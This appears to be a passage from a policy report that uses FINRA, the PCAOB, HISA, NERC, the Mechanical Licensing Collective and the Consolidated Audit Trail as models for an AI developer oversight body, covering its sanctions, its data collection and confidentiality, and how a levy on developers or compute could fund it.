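FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it, and can bar individuals from the business for life. No statute caps its fines. The PCAOB's fines do have statutory maximums, which the 2002 act set for firms at $2 million for ordinary violations and $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeated misconduct. HISA can also take back prize money and change the order of finish in a race.

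NERC can fine a company and limit its activities, but it has no real equivalent of expulsion, because a utility cannot shut down without cutting off its customers.

| Body | Heaviest sanction | Limit on fines | First appeal outside the body | Does the penalty wait for the appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Expulsion of a firm, lifetime bar on a person | None in statute | SEC | Usually, but not for expulsions and bars |
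| PCAOB | Permanent loss of registration | $15 million per firm, $750,000 per person, before inflation | SEC | Yes, unless the SEC orders otherwise |
| HISA | Lifetime ban from racing | Set in HISA's rules | FTC administrative law judge | No, unless the FTC orders a delay |
| NERC | Fine or limits on operations | $1,584,648 per violation per day | FERC | No, unless FERC orders a delay |

The agencies also differ in what they can do on appeal. The SEC can raise or lower a PCAOB penalty, but it can only lower or cancel a FINRA penalty. An audit firm that appeals therefore risks a larger penalty, while a brokerage does not. In horse racing, an FTC judge reviews the case afresh rather than checking HISA's decision for errors.

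Whether a penalty takes effect before an appeal is decided would matter a great deal in AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a company whose model is off the market for half a year may gain very little from winning its appeal. But if every appeal suspended the penalty, a company could keep a dangerous model available just by appealing.

### Which sanctions could apply to an AI developer?

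The mildest penalty is a corrective order. Thomas gives two examples, extra testing for a borderline model and stricter monitoring for a repeat offender, and would let the industry body impose both. A voluntary body could impose the same orders on its members by contract, but only a statute could bind a company that wants to leave.

Congress would have to authorize fines, set a maximum, and provide for notice, a hearing and agency review. Thomas puts the computing cost of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, so a developer could treat a $15 million fine as a minor expense. NERC's daily maximum, by contrast, would add up to about $578 million over a year for one violation. A daily fine suits a missing report on computing power or an overdue incident report, because the fine grows until the company files. It suits a false report less well, unless the statute counts every day until the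 company corrects the report.

Suspending a model would require a law that makes compliance a condition of offering it. In April Thomas proposed giving this power to the industry body, with the agency able to act if the body failed to. By July he expected the agency to handle suspensions and large fines itself. The Cato essay goes further and proposes a legal limit on the body's power. Either only an agency could block a model, or the body's decision would take effect only after prompt agency review. Congress would also set deadlines for the review and decide whether a developer could keep the model running under temporary safeguards until it was finished. None of these measures would recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

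Expulsion hurts a company only if it cannot lawfully do business without belonging to the body. A federal appeals court has also held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC has reviewed the case. Expulsion is a less credible threat in AI than in finance. FINRA can remove one firm without much effect on the market, but an AI body would be shutting out one of the few companies able to build frontier models.

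Sanctions against individuals have received less attention in the AI proposals, although FINRA and the PCAOB both use them. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on a developer's evaluations could be required to hold a license from the body. Congress would have to make the license a legal requirement, or a company could have someone without a license sign instead. A monitoring body could also license the person who certifies a developer's figures on chips and training runs. Revoking that license would be a more proportionate punishment for a false figure than taking a model away from its users, and the risk of losing a career would give the person a strong reason to check the figures.

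## How do such bodies get data from companies, and how do they protect it?

A penalty for false reporting deters companies only if the monitoring body can detect false reports. Existing bodies get data from companies in three ways: they receive standard reports on a schedule, demand particular records, and send inspectors to read company files. The fullest examples of scheduled reporting are two American systems, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) and the Consolidated Audit Trail. Streaming services tell the MLC every month which songs people played. Stock exchanges and brokers send the Audit Trail a record of their orders every trading day.

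### Song royalties and the monthly usage report

A streamed track involves two copyrights. A record company usually owns the recording, while songwriters and their publishers own the song itself. A streaming service needs a mechanical license to reproduce the song. Before 2021, services had to license each song separately, often without knowing who owned it. They failed to find many owners, some of whom sued. Wixen Music Publishing demanded at least $1.6 billion from Spotify in a suit filed at the end of 2017.

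The Copyright Office had described the failings of this system in a 2015 report. The Office and Congress then spent three years consulting the industry before the Music Modernization Act of 2018, according to testimony by the Register of Copyrights, Perlmutter (2026). The act introduced a blanket license, which the Collective administers. A service files one notice and can then stream practically any released song, as long as it reports what it played and pays the royalties.

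The U.S. Copyright Office's *Reports of usage and payment for blanket licensees* requires licensees to report every month, when they pay, and again every year. Suppose a service streams a cover of an old song two million times in March. By mid-May it must send the Collective the recording's title, performer and number of plays, plus whatever it knows about the songwriters and publishers. The Collective's software searches a database of owners' claims for the matching song, and staff investigate some of the recordings it cannot match. The Collective then calculates the song's share of the royalties and divides it among the registered owners. If it cannot identify an owner, it holds the money for at least three years, and anyone can search the public database and make a claim.

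Each service therefore reports the information it has, and the Collective combines the records. The services must still make reasonable efforts to get songwriters' details from the record companies.

Once every three years, the Collective may also send in an independent accountant to verify up to three years of a service's payments. If the accountant finds that the service underpaid by 10% or more, the service pays for the audit. Song owners have a similar right to audit the Collective.

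A service is in default if it fails to report, sends seriously deficient reports or does not pay. The Collective sends it a notice, and the license ends automatically unless the service fixes the problem within 60 days. Once the license ends, the service is infringing copyright, and damages can reach $150,000 per song if the infringement is willful. The service can ask a federal court to decide whether the Collective was right to end the license. Under a U.S. Code (2018) provision, a service that misses the deadline for its license notice cannot get a blanket license for three years.

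In its two best-known disputes, the Collective sued the service rather than ending its license. In February 2024 it sued Pandora over royalties for its free, advertising-funded service, which Pandora regarded as online radio that needed no mechanical license. In May 2024 it sued Spotify, which had added audiobooks to its Premium subscription and started reporting it as a bundle, a category with lower royalties. A federal judge dismissed the Spotify case in January 2025, then allowed an amended complaint that September. Both cases were about which legal category a product belonged in, so auditing play counts would not have settled either. An AI body should expect the same kind of argument over what counts as a single training run or a new model.

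The streaming services pay the Collective's costs through a levy, which royalty judges set if the two sides cannot agree. The services had paid a quarter of a billion dollars by June 2026, according to *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association, DIMA. Yet they have no vote on the Collective's board, where publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats and songwriters hold the other four. The Digital Licensee Coordinator, which represents the services, has one nonvoting seat.

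This keeps the companies that supply the data from running the body that checks it, but large publishers can gain when matching fails. After the holding period, the Collective can distribute unmatched money to known owners according to their market share.

The Copyright Office reviews the Collective's designation every five years. The Collective must show that it is a nonprofit created by copyright owners, has substantial support among them and can do the job. The Office opened its first review in January 2024 and collected submissions until July, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024). The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) announced on June 3, 2026 that the Collective would keep its role. The Collective expects the next review to begin in January 2029 (MLC, 2026).

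The threat of replacement is probably weak. The review took 28 months, and according to the MLC, no other applicant met all the criteria in 2019. The Office also cannot change who sits on the board, because Congress wrote the allocation of seats into the act.

### A record of every stock order

For decades, American regulators who suspected market manipulation sent brokers paper questionnaires known as blue sheets. The electronic version still in use covers only completed trades, but some manipulation relies on orders that never lead to a trade. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail later that month.

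The Consolidated Audit Trail took another 14 years to finish. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The exchanges and FINRA own the system jointly. They dismissed their first contractor in 2019, and a FINRA subsidiary now runs it.

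Brokers and exchanges report every step of an order: its origin, each transfer to another firm, any change or cancellation, and the trade itself. Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares, and A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Broker A reports the order under its own identification number and reports sending it to B. Broker B reports receiving it from A and sending it on. The exchange reports the order's arrival and the trade. In what the SEC calls a "daisy chain," the system connects A's record to B's and B's to the exchange's, then gives the whole chain one number.

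Both the sender and the receiver report each transfer, so a missing or incorrect report from one can show up as a mismatch with the other's report. The firms then have a fixed timetable for corrections.

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day after the trading day | Firms and exchanges submit their reports |
| Noon, the same day | The operator finishes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
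| 8 a.m., two days after | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., three days after | Firms submit corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators can see the corrected, linked data |

Some trading firms want to stop reporting orders that the exchanges also report. In April 2026, years after reporting began, the SEC was still asking whether collecting reports from both firms and exchanges makes the data materially more accurate. Its staff also found that accepting reports in a range of formats uses extra computing power and makes the data harder to interpret. An AI body could easily avoid the formatting problem by setting a single format before the first report arrives.

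The consolidated audit trail cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year and to process 14.6 trillion records. By 2024 it was receiving 154 trillion, more than ten times as many, and the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief." The exchanges reduced the 2025 budget twice and set the 2026 budget at about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate. Part of the saving came from slower processing and keeping less data. In March 2026 the SEC let the exchanges delete most data after three years and some options quotes after six months. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) put the savings from the March changes at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

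Trading volume explains much of the increase, but the brokers also blame how the exchanges run the system. Each exchange has one vote on the operating committee, even when one company owns several. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four corporate groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers supply much of the data and pay part of the cost, but they sit only on an advisory committee. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, their trade association, SIFMA, blamed the overruns on "insular decision making." A federal appeals court separately threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025.

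On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would send the SEC much the same data as now, but Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The SEC aims to cut annual costs by more than $100 million, which would be a very large cut if the SEC is measuring against the 2026 budget. FINRA, Nasdaq and the brokers' association had all supported public funding before the proposal, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

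The Consolidated Audit Trail, the largest data system that American self-regulatory organizations have built, may soon pass to the government, with the support of several of the organizations that own it. This is evidence against having a committee of competitors run a shared database. It is weaker evidence against industry-funded monitoring in general, because FINRA ran an earlier order database on its own for more than two decades and closed it only in 2021, once the Audit Trail was reliable enough to replace it.

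### How the Audit Trail lost its personal data

The 2016 plan for the Audit Trail would have required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and account numbers, as well as their orders. Critics feared that hackers would steal the data and that the government would use it to watch people without a warrant. The American Securities Association, a trade group for smaller financial firms, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and argued that collecting personal information violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

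The SEC retreated in stages:

- In March 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals.
- In February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and years of birth for Americans, a few weeks after FINRA's chief executive had called for an end to collecting personal information on retail investors.
- On January 13, 2026 it made both exemptions permanent, extended the second to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details already in the system.

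Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. The broker turns the customer's Social Security number into a coded value and sends only that value. An isolated part of the Audit Trail then transforms it into a permanent customer number, which regulators see next to the orders. The second step matters because a Social Security number has only nine digits, so anyone who knew the broker's formula could run all one billion possibilities through it and look for a match.

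A regulator has to ask the broker who the customer is. Most of these requests go through the electronic blue-sheet system, and firms have ten business days to answer. The compromise therefore slows regulators down, and it also has some gaps. A foreigner who uses different identity documents at different brokers may get several customer numbers, which hides part of that person's trading. In December 2025 the exchanges suggested dropping customer numbers altogether to save money, although the New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC that July that it needed them to meet its regulatory duties.

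In July 2026, the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of case files. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the association called the leak proof of the danger of holding personal data. The files did not come from the Audit Trail, so the leak is weak evidence about that system's defenses, but it does show that data is not necessarily safe with a government agency. Hackers also broke into the SEC's system for company filings in 2016.

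Staff at the SEC and the exchanges may use Audit Trail data only for surveillance and regulation, except that an exchange may also use the raw data it submitted itself for commercial purposes. Staff log in with multi-factor authentication, the system records what they do, and information barriers keep unauthorized staff away from the data. In its April review, the SEC was still asking how to stop an insider from searching for a particular person out of political or personal hostility. Removing the names makes such a search much harder, whatever access the insider has.

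### Powers to demand information

Scheduled reports cover only what the rule-writers thought to ask for. A body needs the power to demand more information to follow up on a suspicion. Existing bodies differ in how broad that power is.

FINRA's power to demand information comes from its Rule 8210. In any investigation or routine examination, FINRA staff can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a member firm or anyone who works for one, and can inspect and copy the firm's books. They don't need a judge's approval, and they can demand information from people for two years after they leave the industry. But FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, so it can't compel a firm's customers, suppliers or other outsiders to provide information. Its power depends on firms and their staff valuing membership. FINRA can suspend someone who ignores a request, and the suspension becomes a permanent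 bar if that person does nothing for three months.

The PCAOB relies on visits to audit firms. The 2002 act calls for an inspection every year at firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years at firms that audit 100 or fewer. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They interview the auditors and read their working papers, which record the evidence they gathered and their conclusions. Auditors must keep these papers for seven years. If investigators need information from someone outside the audit firm, such as an executive at a client company, the Board can ask the SEC to issue a subpoena.

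NERC must consult the industry before sending a standing request for data. It shows the draft to FERC, publishes it for 45 days of comment and then takes it to its board, though it has a faster procedure for urgent threats. Grid companies must provide information that NERC needs for its statutory work. But NERC's fines are for breaking reliability standards, so dealing with a company that ignores a data request is mostly up to FERC.

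| Body | Main source of data | Who must provide it | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Licensing Collective | Monthly reports, periodic audits | Streaming services with a blanket license | Loss of the license after 60 days |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Daily reports | Exchanges and brokers | Penalties from the SEC, FINRA or an exchange |
| FINRA | Demands under Rule 8210, examinations | Member firms and their staff | Suspension, then expulsion or a bar |
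| PCAOB | Inspection of audit files | Registered audit firms and their staff | Fines or loss of registration |
| NERC | Audits, data requests after consultation | Users, owners and operators of the grid | Referral to FERC |

The PCAOB's powers are the best fit for AI. Much of the evidence about a frontier model is in the developer's internal records, such as test results and messages between engineers, and no standard form would capture it all. Outsiders such as cloud companies, contractors and former employees have some of the rest, and FINRA's approach would not reach them. An AI body should therefore be able to ask its supervising agency for a subpoena that a court can enforce. NERC's consultation procedure would suit a new quarterly report on computing power, but it would be far too slow after an incident.

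### How the PCAOB got into China

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the auditors of China-based companies listed on American stock exchanges to open their files to the PCAOB. Chinese authorities refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. The PCAOB could have revoked the registration of Chinese audit firms, which would have left about 200 companies without an acceptable auditor. It negotiated instead, and the talks produced little.

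Congress acted after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed that December, ordered the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the Board formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

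In August 2022 the two countries reached an agreement that let the Board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 of its employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the Board announced that it had full access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. At the end of 2022 Congress kept up the pressure to allow inspections by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

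The timing strongly suggests that the threat of a trading ban secured the agreement after years of talks had failed. The threat had a fixed date and fell on companies that badly wanted to keep their American investors. It did not work on every company, since five large state-owned ones, including PetroChina and China Life, announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for China to agree, because they had the most sensitive files.

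Thomas's July plan for AI would impose a similar sanction by barring American cloud companies from offering a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified it. This would give foreign developers that earn a lot from American customers a reason to open their records, but those that release their models for anyone to download, or sell mostly at home, would lose little by refusing.

### Keeping the records secret

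Companies are more willing to be frank with inspectors if competitors and plaintiffs will not see what they hand over. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, documents that the PCAOB receives or prepares for an inspection are privileged, so people suing an audit firm cannot obtain them from the PCAOB or use them in court. The documents are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the PCAOB can share them with the SEC, prosecutors and some other regulators. The privilege does not cover the firm's ordinary working papers, which a plaintiff can still demand from the firm.

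The PCAOB splits each inspection report into a public and a private part. The public part describes failures in particular audits without naming the companies audited. Criticism of the audit firm's quality controls, meaning the way it trains, supervises and checks its auditors, goes in the private part. If the firm fixes those problems to the Board's satisfaction within twelve months, the criticism is never made public. Otherwise the Board publishes it.

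This gives firms a reason to cooperate and a deadline. But investors may rely on an auditor for a year or more without knowing that its regulator found serious weaknesses, and they never find out about the ones the auditor fixed. Publication can also come long after the twelve months end. The Board completed a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but did not release its criticisms of the firm's quality controls until October 2011.

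Twelve months would be too long for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. A period of 60 or 90 days would be more useful for weaknesses in testing or internal supervision. Security flaws need separate treatment, because publishing an unfixed flaw as a punishment would help attackers.

In 2020 FERC and NERC, which oversee the reliability of the US electricity grid, stopped publishing notices of cybersecurity violations because even edited versions could help someone plan an attack. As a result, customers and state officials cannot tell which utilities repeatedly fail to protect their systems. An AI body could reduce this problem by publishing the company's name, the seriousness of the violation and the fine, while keeping the technical details private.

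Confidential data can also leak to the regulated companies. Starting in 2015, several former and serving PCAOB employees leaked to KPMG which of its audits the Board planned to inspect. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits again before the inspections. The firm paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. Staff at an AI body would face the same temptation to leak its unpublished safety tests, and the body would recruit from very few companies, which could offer its staff better-paid jobs.

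Board members can also misuse confidential data. The Music Modernization Act required the Copyright Office to write rules against such misuse by the Collective's board and staff, because the publishers on the board also negotiate with the streaming services. Most AI proposals would put developers on the board. Those members could vote on rules and budgets without seeing another developer's files.

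### What to collect from an AI developer

A developer's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model, and the developer cannot disable the stolen copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Collecting every company's weights in one place would create a far more dangerous target than the investor register that the SEC abandoned. The PCAOB's approach is safer because the files stay with the company and inspectors go there to examine them.

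The body could store a hash of a model's weights to confirm that the developer released the same model the body had tested. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. Nobody could recover the weights from the hash by trying every possibility, because the weights are far too large. Developers alter their models after testing, for example by compressing them to run more cheaply, so they would have to register each version.

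Testing on the developer's premises protects the model's weights, but a developer that runs the tests on its own computers could record every question. Hassabis wants tests that companies have never seen. To keep both the weights and the tests secret, the developer and the body could load them onto a sealed machine that neither controls alone. This is harder to arrange than testing on the developer's premises, and both would have to trust the people who built the machine.

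The Collective's combination of short regular reports and occasional audits suits training records. A developer could report the dates of each large training run, the chips it used and the total number of operations, and keep the detailed logs for inspectors to request. The law would have to require developers to keep these logs for a set period, such as the auditors' seven years, because a company could otherwise delete them before anyone had a reason to look. For a run on rented chips, the cloud company could report the same job, and the monitoring body could check the two reports against each other, as the Audit Trail does with reports from two brokers.

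The cost of the Audit Trail is a poor guide to the cost of such a register, because a dozen developers might produce only a few hundred reports a year, which would fit in a spreadsheet. The main expense would be hiring people who can judge whether the reports are true.

Customer data should mostly stay with the developer. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and a central collection of those conversations would be more revealing than a list of share orders. A body that monitors deployments needs to know which models are in use, roughly how many people use them and for what kinds of work, all of which it could learn from totals. If it suspected someone of using a model to plan an attack, it could ask the developer for that account's records, as regulators now ask brokers for a customer's name.

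Following one person across several AI companies would be harder than following an investor across brokers. Brokers have to verify their customers' identities, so they can derive a coded number from a government identifier, but many people use AI services with only an email address. A shared customer number would therefore require AI companies to start checking identity documents, which would create the same kind of personal data store that the SEC spent six years removing.

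## Who should pay, and how should the charge be set?

Existing bodies raise money in one of two ways. The PCAOB, NERC and HISA set a budget and then divide it among the payers by a formula. FINRA sets its rates years ahead, so its revenue depends on how busy the stock market is. The Mechanical Licensing Collective's levy is also based on its costs, but the streaming services that pay it can negotiate the amount.

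### The formulas in use

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act divides the PCAOB's levy on listed companies by market value. A company with 1% of the combined value of all the companies charged pays 1% of their share of the levy, and the smallest companies pay nothing. Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, reports a 2026 budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million. A listed company with a 1% share would therefore pay about $2.8 million, a trivial sum for a business of that size.

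FINRA charges its members based on their revenue, staff and trading. At the 2026 rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, a firm with revenue of $40 million pays $1,200 on the first million, 0.1827% on the next $24 million and 0.3909% on the last $15 million, for a total of $103,683. It pays another $22,800 if it employs 100 registered brokers, and $1.95 for each sale of 10,000 shares. The revenue rate is highest between $25 million and $50 million and falls to about 0.055% between $100 million and $5 billion.

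FINRA expects $1,623 million in operating revenue for 2026, most of it from these charges, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). About a quarter comes from fees for particular services, such as licensing exams. Operating expenses are lower, at $1,224 million. FINRA returned $150 million to its members because its income in 2024 and 2025 was above forecast.

NERC and its six regional entities divide their costs among the utilities that supply customers, based on electricity consumption. The utilities recover the charge through electricity prices. MRO, the regional entity for the upper Midwest, plans to charge its utilities $26.7 million in 2027, according to its *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026). A utility that connects several large data centers takes on a bigger share of the bill. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association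 (2026) and two allied groups asked NERC to explain how growing demand would change what each utility owes.

HISA charges by the start, meaning one horse running in one race. It bills on a forecast of each state's starts and corrects the bills at the end of the year. A state racing commission can choose to pay for everyone in the state. Otherwise HISA splits the state's share among racetracks, owners, trainers and jockeys. The FTC's *Order Reaffirming the Commission's Prior Order Approving the Assessment Methodology Rule Modification* (2026) defends leaving out grooms, on the grounds that they earn too little, and veterinarians, on the grounds that they might stop treating racehorses if doing so meant owing a fee.

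The Mechanical Licensing Collective's levy has to cover the Collective's reasonable costs. The Copyright Royalty Judges set the first levy by adopting a figure that the Collective and the streaming services had agreed on.

| Body | What the charge depends on | Latest figures | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Companies' market value, brokers' capital | $306.0 million levy for 2026 | SEC approves the budget and the levy |
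| FINRA | Members' revenue, staff and trading | $1,089 million expected from these charges in 2026 | FINRA's board approves the budget, and fee changes go to the SEC |
| NERC | Electricity consumption | Charges up 6.9% in 2026, including the regional entities | FERC |
| HISA | Starts | $78.4 million budget for 2026 | FTC |
| Mechanical Licensing Collective | The Collective's costs | About $250 million in total by June 2026 | Copyright Royalty Judges |

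### Approving the budget and spending the fines

The SEC's review of the PCAOB's 2026 budget took ten months. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the Board sent an outline in March 2025, received guidance, submitted a preliminary budget and got comments back in November. It adopted the final version in December, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins justified this scrutiny by saying that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers.

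A body funded by a levy can still be affected by federal budget politics. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though taxpayers do not fund it. The Board had to set aside $22.8 million in 2025, which it could spend in 2026, and must set aside another $20.6 million this year.

The FTC approves HISA's budget if it serves the purposes of the horse-racing act "in a prudent and cost-effective manner" and income will cover spending. HISA needs further approval to exceed the total or to overspend any one line by 10% or more. It filed its 2026 budget in August 2025, but the FTC did not approve it until April 13, 2026, more than a quarter of the way through the budget year (FTC, *Order Approving the Budget for 2026*, 2026). FERC was quicker with NERC and the regional entities, accepting their 2026 budgets on October 30, 2025, according to WECC, the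 western regional entity. An AI statute could guard against such a delay by letting the body continue at the previous year's budget until the agency decides.

FINRA has the most freedom. Its own board approves its budget, but FINRA must file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes the filing for comment (FINRA, *2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026).

A body funded by fines has a financial reason to impose them. FINRA's budget assumes it will collect none. It keeps fines in a separate account, and its board can spend them only on technology and other one-off projects, education and training, new legal requirements, or rebuilding depleted reserves. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and spent $84.9 million on permitted uses. Fines still save members money, since FINRA would otherwise have paid for much of that software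 and training out of fees or reserves.

The PCAOB's statute sends its fines to scholarships for accounting students, which removes the temptation to use fines to raise money. Grid regulators use penalties to help fund their budgets. The Texas regional entity's 2026 funding includes $429,600 in penalties and $19.8 million in charges (Texas RE, 2026). This is probably harmless when penalties supply about 2% of the money. In AI, one large fine could exceed the body's annual budget, so the PCAOB's rule would be safer.

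### Three charges that courts rejected

Courts struck down two fee schemes in 2025 and ruled against a third in April 2026 because of how the regulators had designed, justified or adopted the charge. None of the courts objected to charging an industry for its own supervision.

The first scheme paid for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that charged a third of the cost to buyers' brokers, a third to sellers' brokers and a third to the exchanges, but let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on a 2016 economic analysis when the system had since become far more expensive.

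The replacement gives brokers the same basic share. FINRA's fee for May to December 2026 is meant to recover about two-thirds of the system's budgeted costs from brokers, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA's Micro-Fee*, a summary of the official notice. Brokers must also pay about $39 million toward older costs. The exchanges are covering their third by canceling loans, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Makes Brokers Pay for Old Audit Trail Costs* (2026). In November, the SEC proposed funding the Audit Trail from its own budget, which would end the dispute over shares.

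The second case arose under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets the European Commission charge online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The Commission divided the cost mainly by number of users, and Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put its method of counting users in decisions addressed to each company. The method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to adopt a method in the proper form.

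European law also caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual profit, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing, however many people use it. A similar cap would exempt any AI developer that spends more than it earns.

The third case concerned HISA's original formula, which counted prize money as well as starts, so tracks with rich races paid more. Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, argued that Congress had allowed HISA to base the charge only on starts. On April 1, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky found the formula unlawful and wrote that the FTC had "abdicated its duty" to check HISA's work, according to TrueNicks' *CDI Prevails Over HISA in Fee Assessment Litigation* (2026). HISA had already switched to a starts-only formula in January, but a week before the Kentucky ruling, a court in Iowa sent that formula back to the FTC because one phrase in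 the FTC's approval suggested that the agency had deferred to HISA. In June the FTC replied that it had reviewed the new formula independently, and kept it.

An AI statute could avoid most of this litigation by stating what the charge is based on and whether the payers may pass it on. The supervising agency would still have to check the body's arithmetic itself and explain its approval.

### Thomas's charge on computing power

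Thomas proposes collecting the money from compute providers, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The body would set its budget, and the supervising agency would approve it. The statute would set a minimum charge to keep the body from being underfunded and a maximum to limit its growth, both as percentages of spending on compute.

Thomas gives two reasons for charging the providers. The use of foreign and open-weight models on American servers would help fund the body, even if their developers never joined it, and no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. The charge could also be very small. If the covered spending were $300 billion a year, a 0.05% charge would cover an annual budget of $150 million.

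Spending on compute is hard to define. Google and Meta run AI in their own data centers, so there is no sale to charge. The levy would have to be based on an estimate of what the same computing power would cost to rent, or charged per chip instead. Other developers could avoid the levy by renting servers abroad. Some payers would have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a hospital that rents chips to analyze scans. Limiting the charge to the most advanced AI chips would exempt ordinary cloud customers but not the hospital.

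The plan would also spread the leverage less widely than Thomas suggests, because a few companies supply much of America's cloud computing. One of them, Google, is also a frontier developer, and two others, Microsoft and Amazon, have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

A minimum charge set as a percentage of compute spending could bring in too much money in a fast-growing industry. If spending doubled, the minimum would double too, whether or not the body had more work to do. Rebates like FINRA's are one remedy. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would be simpler.

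The plan would do little to deter new companies. They would pay as they rented computing power, with no lump sum at the start.

### Charging developers directly

A charge on revenue is even easier on newcomers, because a company with no sales pays nothing. For the same reason, it would miss a developer that trains a powerful model but uses it only internally. A company like Google would also have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising and office software revenue, and would have an incentive to keep the AI figure low. Developers could pass the charge on through higher prices, as far as competition allowed.

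Charging by training compute would reach a developer with no sales. But developers would then save money by underreporting their compute, the figure the body most needs to be accurate. They could also stop a training run just below the threshold, or carry it out through a foreign subsidiary. A new company would pay before it had earned anything, and might have no customers to pass the cost on to. Even so, Thomas expects membership to cost little compared with frontier-scale computing. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing, a charge of $10 million would add 1%.

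A flat fee per model would be the simplest to bill and would roughly follow the cost of testing. But it would burden small developers most, because they have fewer customers to spread it over, and it would encourage all developers to describe new models as updates to old ones. The FTC's worry about veterinarians also applies, because a fee on submitting a model for testing discourages submissions. A flat fee would work better as a supplement, like FINRA's exam fees, than as the main source of funding.

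If Congress charged developers directly, revenue would probably be the best basis for the charge, with a minimum payment for any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold. The minimum would apply even to developers with no sales. Underreporting compute would not lower a company's bill as long as the reported figure stayed above the threshold.

### An illustrative levy

Suppose an AI body employs 100 specialists at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each and spends another $50 million a year on testing. It would need $150 million a year. The five developers below, their revenues and their shares of the industry's training compute are invented.

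| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of training compute | Bill by revenue | Bill by training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 30% | $75 million | $45 million |
| B | $40 billion | 20% | $50 million | $30 million |
| C | $15 billion | 35% | $18.75 million | $52.5 million |
| D | $4 billion | 10% | $5 million | $15 million |
| E | $1 billion | 5% | $1.25 million | $7.5 million |

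If the charge is based on revenue, every company pays 0.125% of its sales, and A supplies half the budget. Under a charge based on training compute, C pays the most, at 35% of the budget, and E pays six times what it would under the revenue formula. Developers would therefore fight over the formula, as Churchill Downs did, even though none of these bills would threaten a company's survival.

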